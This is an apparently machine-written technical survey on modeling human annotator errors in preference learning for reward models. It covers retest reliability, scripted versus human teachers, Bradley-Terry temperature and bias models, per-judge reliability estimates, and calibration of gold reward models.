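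In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared answers to their own ChatGPT queries, some written with access to personal memories, and repeated 75 comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called the answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", though the 59% is based on 29 comparisons and is not statistically distinguishable from 50%. An agreement rate of 68% corresponds to an error rate of 20%. This estimate is rough because the agreement rate has a standard error of at least 5 percentage points and switching to "about the same" counted as a change.

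A retest can also mislead, because people may remember their earlier answer and look more reliable than they are. Someone who misses the same fluently written mistake both times will also appear to have a stable preference. Some annotators have no preference to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found an annotator who rated the same brief exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

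Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, 5% repetition adds only $250 to a $5,000 labeling budget. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, which leaves a standard error of about 10 percentage points on one person's retest rate. That is precise enough to identify someone who answers at random, but not to rank careful annotators.

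### Scripted and human teachers on the same tasks

A more direct check is to train the same system on human and simulated labels and compare the results. Christiano and colleagues found that human labels often worked slightly less well than synthetic ones on Atari games. A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), put the human mistake rate at 5% to 10% and tested a synthetic judge that made random mistakes at several rates. Error rates of 5% to 10% did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge, so random mistakes explained only part of the human shortfall. A good way to use a simulated judge is to match the human error rate first, then study any remaining gap between the human and simulated results.

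*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) compares three reward models on labels from people and from a scripted teacher, the robotics term for a perfectly accurate simulated judge. The first model scores each moment of a clip separately and adds up the scores. The second, an LSTM, is a network with a memory that takes earlier moments into account. The third, the Preference Transformer, also learns how much weight to give each moment. The table shows average scores over four datasets per group, with eight runs on each dataset.

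| Tasks | Teacher | Moment by moment | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | scripted | 26 | 39 | 50 |
| Maze | human | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Walking and hopping | scripted | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| Walking and hopping | human | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Robot arm | scripted | 77 | 73 | 78 |
| Robot arm | human | 73 | 69 | 75 |

The ranking of methods changes only for walking and hopping, where the LSTM wins with scripted labels and the Preference Transformer wins with human labels. This reversal is due to one hopping dataset with highly variable results, and without it the Preference Transformer comes first with both kinds of labels. The change in the size of its lead is stronger evidence that the two kinds of labels give different results. In the maze, it beat the LSTM by 11 points with scripted labels and by 25 with human labels, so a test using only scripted labels would have understated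 its advantage by more than half.

Kim and colleagues also measured how often the scripted and human teachers disagreed, and they describe the rates as "quite high" on every task. Random slips apparently weren't the main reason. In one maze example, the scripted teacher preferred a four-legged robot that had flipped over but was closer to the goal, while the person preferred the one still on its feet. The instructions told people to mark down fallen robots, but the maze's gold reward ignores falls, so the comparison was bound to produce some disagreement. The human teachers were the researchers themselves, who surely made fewer careless errors than hired annotators would.

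A method can also do worse with a perfect scripted teacher than with people. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), two methods did about equally well with either teacher, but the Preference Transformer combined with a learning algorithm called CQL did much worse on scripted labels.

Other comparisons found smaller differences. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones. The largest drop was from 108 to 91, on a walking task. The comparison covers only one method, so it can't show whether people would rank methods differently. Two of its robot-arm tasks also have the same score and standard deviation with scripted labels, which may be a copying error. In *MENTOR* (2024), human and synthetic labels differed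 on 10% to 20% of comparisons, but learning went about equally well with either on the two tasks tested. The researchers concluded that synthetic labels could replace human ones in their other experiments. That may be reasonable for tasks whose score captures nearly everything people care about, but the maze results show how that substitution can go wrong.

A language model is the obvious choice for a more realistic judge of written answers. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) tested how well language models predict the judgments of particular people. Random choice would be right 33% of the time. A generic judge averaged 45% on harmlessness and 50% on helpfulness, and adding examples of the person's earlier judgments raised this to only 48% and 51%. Individual people's labels seem hard to imitate this way, although these averages include some poor settings.

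### Does agreement rise with the gap?

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that annotators agree more on pairs with wider reward gaps. In the retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people did repeat strong preferences more often than slight ones, but the difference is only about 1.4 times its standard error. *STATe-of-Thoughts* found no such rise, with agreement of 58% on pairs with small gaps, 52% on medium ones and 58% on large ones. But those gaps came from Bradley-Terry scores fitted to a language model's choices. If different things persuade the model and the annotators, the result is weak evidence about the formula. A proper test needs many human labels on each pair, so that the gap can also be estimated from people's choices.

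Experimenters can also copy more than the error rate from human data. *From Weights to Words* (2026) ran 50 simulated participants alongside a study with real ones. Each simulated participant cared strongly about a few qualities, ignored the rest, and made 20 choices with Bradley-Terry noise. The real participants' fitted preferences had a similar shape, which supports the design. But the researchers fitted those preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula, so the match can't show that people's errors follow it.

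### Errors that lean one way

Ghafouri and colleagues provide evidence that consistent and inconsistent annotators differ in their average judgments. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which annotators rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. For each annotator, they compared how much the ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across randomly grouped prompts. Annotators whose ratings varied relatively little within themes counted as consistent. The more consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half.

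To see how this affects majority labels, they repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the inconsistent half reversed it on 11. Their main claim is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips 18.6% of majority labels. If there were 150 prompts, that percentage would fit the two counts added together, and keeping only the consistent half would have changed about 11% of labels. In the abstract, they also say that filtering moves the average rating by 13 points, but this is the difference between the halves. Dropping one half would move the average by about 6.6 points.

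It is also uncertain whether inconsistency caused the changes. Two random halves of the annotators would also disagree on some borderline prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues report no such control. Their inconsistency measure doesn't use repeated items, so an annotator who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones within a theme can look inconsistent. Random answers also pull an annotator's average rating towards the middle of the scale, so inattentive annotators would look permissive if most prompts deserve a high rating. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Still, a simulated judge with only a temperature can't reproduce the strong link between consistency and severity (a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating).

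Confirmation bias also pushes errors in one direction. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, then studied how they checked its answers. In one study, participants researched the answers online and became more confident in them, even when they were wrong. In another, 192 participants discussed hard questions with the model, which answered 75% of them correctly. Reading arguments for both possible answers beforehand made participants more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but not overall.

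These results suggest that extra effort can strengthen an annotator's error, so lowering the temperature may not be a good way to simulate a more diligent annotator. A closer simulation would add a bonus for whatever the AI system claims, just as the biased-judge formula adds one for length. The right size for this bonus is unknown because neither study asked people to choose between two AI answers.

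The 2024 workshop paper *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* notes that reward models trained on human labels often give too much weight to length and agreement with the user, and too little to factual correctness. An experimenter can match a simulated judge's length bonus to human data such as AlpacaFarm's, but would have to guess the size of a bonus for confident tone without a study that varies tone and keeps the content fixed.

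### Circular choices

People's choices can also be circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) measure the share of all three-answer sets that form such a cycle. They applied the measure to language-model judges, but it also works for human labels.

The Bradley-Terry formula allows some cycles, where a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If three answers are equally good and the judge tosses a coin for each pair, the labels will form a cycle a quarter of the time. But under the formula, each cycle is exactly as likely as its reverse, because the odds around the loop multiply to 1. If one person's repeated labels tend to form one cycle more often than its reverse, no set of rewards can explain them, whatever the temperature.

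Pooled labels can be circular even when no individual annotator's preferences are. For example, if one annotator ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A researcher therefore has to keep track of who gave each label to find out whether individuals have circular preferences.

### Estimating a reliability for each judge

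With several judges labeling the same answers, a researcher can estimate how reliable each one is without knowing the gold reward. Crowd-BT, a method from 2013, treats each annotator as a mixture of a skilled judge and a random one, as Qian and colleagues describe it. This amounts to a personal flip rate. Qian and colleagues' own method, BT-σ, gives judge k a personal temperature instead:

P(judge k prefers A) = σ(Δ / T_k)

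The method fits the answers' scores and all the temperatures together, choosing the values that make the judges' preferences most likely. Judges whose preferences often conflict with the shared scores get high temperatures. A single judge's temperature can't be separated from the scale of the scores, but when there are several judges, the ratios between their temperatures measure how noisy they are relative to each other.

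For example, suppose one judge picks the better of two answers 88% of the time and another picks it 73% of the time. Their log-odds are 2 and 1, so the second judge's temperature could be twice the first's. The second judge could also have the same temperature as the first but flip about 20% of labels. A pair of answers with twice the gap in quality would distinguish these explanations, because the second judge would get it right 88% of the time with the higher temperature but only 79% of the time with the flips.

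Researchers probably can't skip this step by screening annotators by background. In Ghafouri and colleagues' data, demographics, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation in consistency.

A judge may also be reliable but have different preferences from other judges. In *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore split each judge's score for an answer into two parts. The first is the consensus score multiplied by the judge's sensitivity, which plays the role of 1/T. The second is the judge's systematic departure from the consensus.

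The paper's example has a coding expert and two general judges. Answer A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete.

| Judge | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding expert | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Each general judge | −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 |

The expert prefers A to B, the buggy answer, 62% of the time, while each of the two general judges prefers A 15% of the time. A wins only 31% of the pooled comparisons, so a standard fit ranks B first, and more labels only reduce the fit's uncertainty. Giving each judge a separate temperature doesn't help, because all three follow the average ranking equally closely. Yu and colleagues' method reveals the conflict, but its consensus still puts B first. Someone has to decide on other grounds that the expert's opinion should count for more.

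### Why choices alone can't separate values from errors

Suppose an annotator regularly picks the longer of two answers. This person may value detail, in which case the true reward should include length, or may want only accuracy and mistake length for accuracy. The biased-judge formula describes both cases, with b as the weight on length, so the labels can be used to estimate b but not to decide whether it reflects a value or an error.

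Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made this point more generally in 2018. Any explanation of behavior pairs a reward with a way of acting on it, and many pairs produce identical behavior. A person who chooses the better answer with probability σ(Δ/T) acts exactly like someone who has the opposite rewards and tends to choose whatever they like least. More data can't tell these explanations apart, because both give every choice the same probability. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the true one.

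In practice, researchers rely on assumptions about people to decide whether a label is an error. For example, they might point out the bug to the general judges and ask again. If the judges switch to A, calling their first label an error assumes that an informed judgment reflects a person's values better than a hasty one. Simulated judges don't require this assumption, because the experimenter has defined the gold reward and any label that departs from it is an error.

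### The case against the formula, and a reply

The Bradley-Terry formula is the two-option case of the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(reward / T). David Lindner and Mennatallah El-Assady argued in 2022 that this model is too simple for human feedback, and that a realistic one should differ between people, depend on context and change over time. The evidence above supports each of these points. The coding expert and the general judges illustrate how people can differ. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who rated two similar requests for help in sabotaging a reactor 100 and 0, apparently because of the wording. The participants who researched GPT-4's answers changed their minds in a predictable direction.

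*RLHF and IIA* (2023) also objects that the model, unlike people, treats near-identical messages as separate options, as Pitis's ten paraphrases illustrate. This doesn't affect the labels of a judge that compares two answers, but it matters once training uses the fitted scores to choose among many.

A simulated judge doesn't have to be realistic to be useful. An experimenter who wants to know whether random flips shrink fitted gaps needs random flips, and human labels would obscure the answer. The similar learning curves in *MENTOR* suggest that for some tasks even a perfect judge is close enough to real people. Realism matters more when the question is which of two methods will work better with people, because the answer can depend on errors that the judge doesn't make. Repeating the comparison with several kinds of judge helps, because if one method wins under temperature noise, a length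 bias and a minority taste, the judge's exact formula probably matters less.

Researchers can also try to make people's judgments fit the formula better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that teaching participants to judge clips by a particular rule, such as the total reward collected, made their labels fit that rule better. But labels from people trained to use total reward still produced comparatively poor reward functions.

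### When the gold reward comes from people

For written answers, the gold reward is often a model trained on human preferences, so it picks up some of people's errors. If annotators favor long answers, the gold model probably does too. An experiment that uses it will then count length as quality, and a method that removes the length bias will get a lower gold reward. Simulation can't detect errors that the gold model and the proxy share.

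A gold model can also have preferences that people don't share. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, pretrained reward models predicted users' clear preferences only 58.8% of the time on average, close to the score from always guessing the more common choice. A model trained on the users' labels reached 72.8%. Automatic evaluators were also substantially more likely than the users to favor answers that used personal memories. If one of the pretrained reward models were the gold reward, many of the users' labels about their own conversations would count as errors.

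If the gold model was trained on human labels with the Bradley-Terry loss and its predicted probabilities are accurate, σ(Δ) is the chance that a person prefers the first answer, so the natural temperature is 1. The probabilities need checking first, because reward models are often too confident. Shen and colleagues found a calibration error of 0.183 for reward models trained on UltraFeedback, meaning that predicted and actual win rates differed by about 18 percentage points on average.

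The experimenter can correct for this with human labels that the gold model has not seen:

1. Calculate the gold gap on each pair, as the human winner's score minus the loser's.
2. Try a range of temperatures, and for each one average −log σ(gap / T) over the pairs.
3. Keep the temperature with the lowest average.

The result expresses human noise on the gold model's scale, which an agreement rate alone can't do. But it also includes the gold model's mistakes and any differences of taste, since both make human labels look less predictable. It therefore probably overstates how randomly people choose, and asking the same people to label the same pairs again would show by how much.

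Researchers can count human errors without a gold model if they use questions with known answers, as Recchia and colleagues did. This works for facts, mathematics and code that someone can run, but the only available standard for tone, tact or usefulness is still what people prefer.
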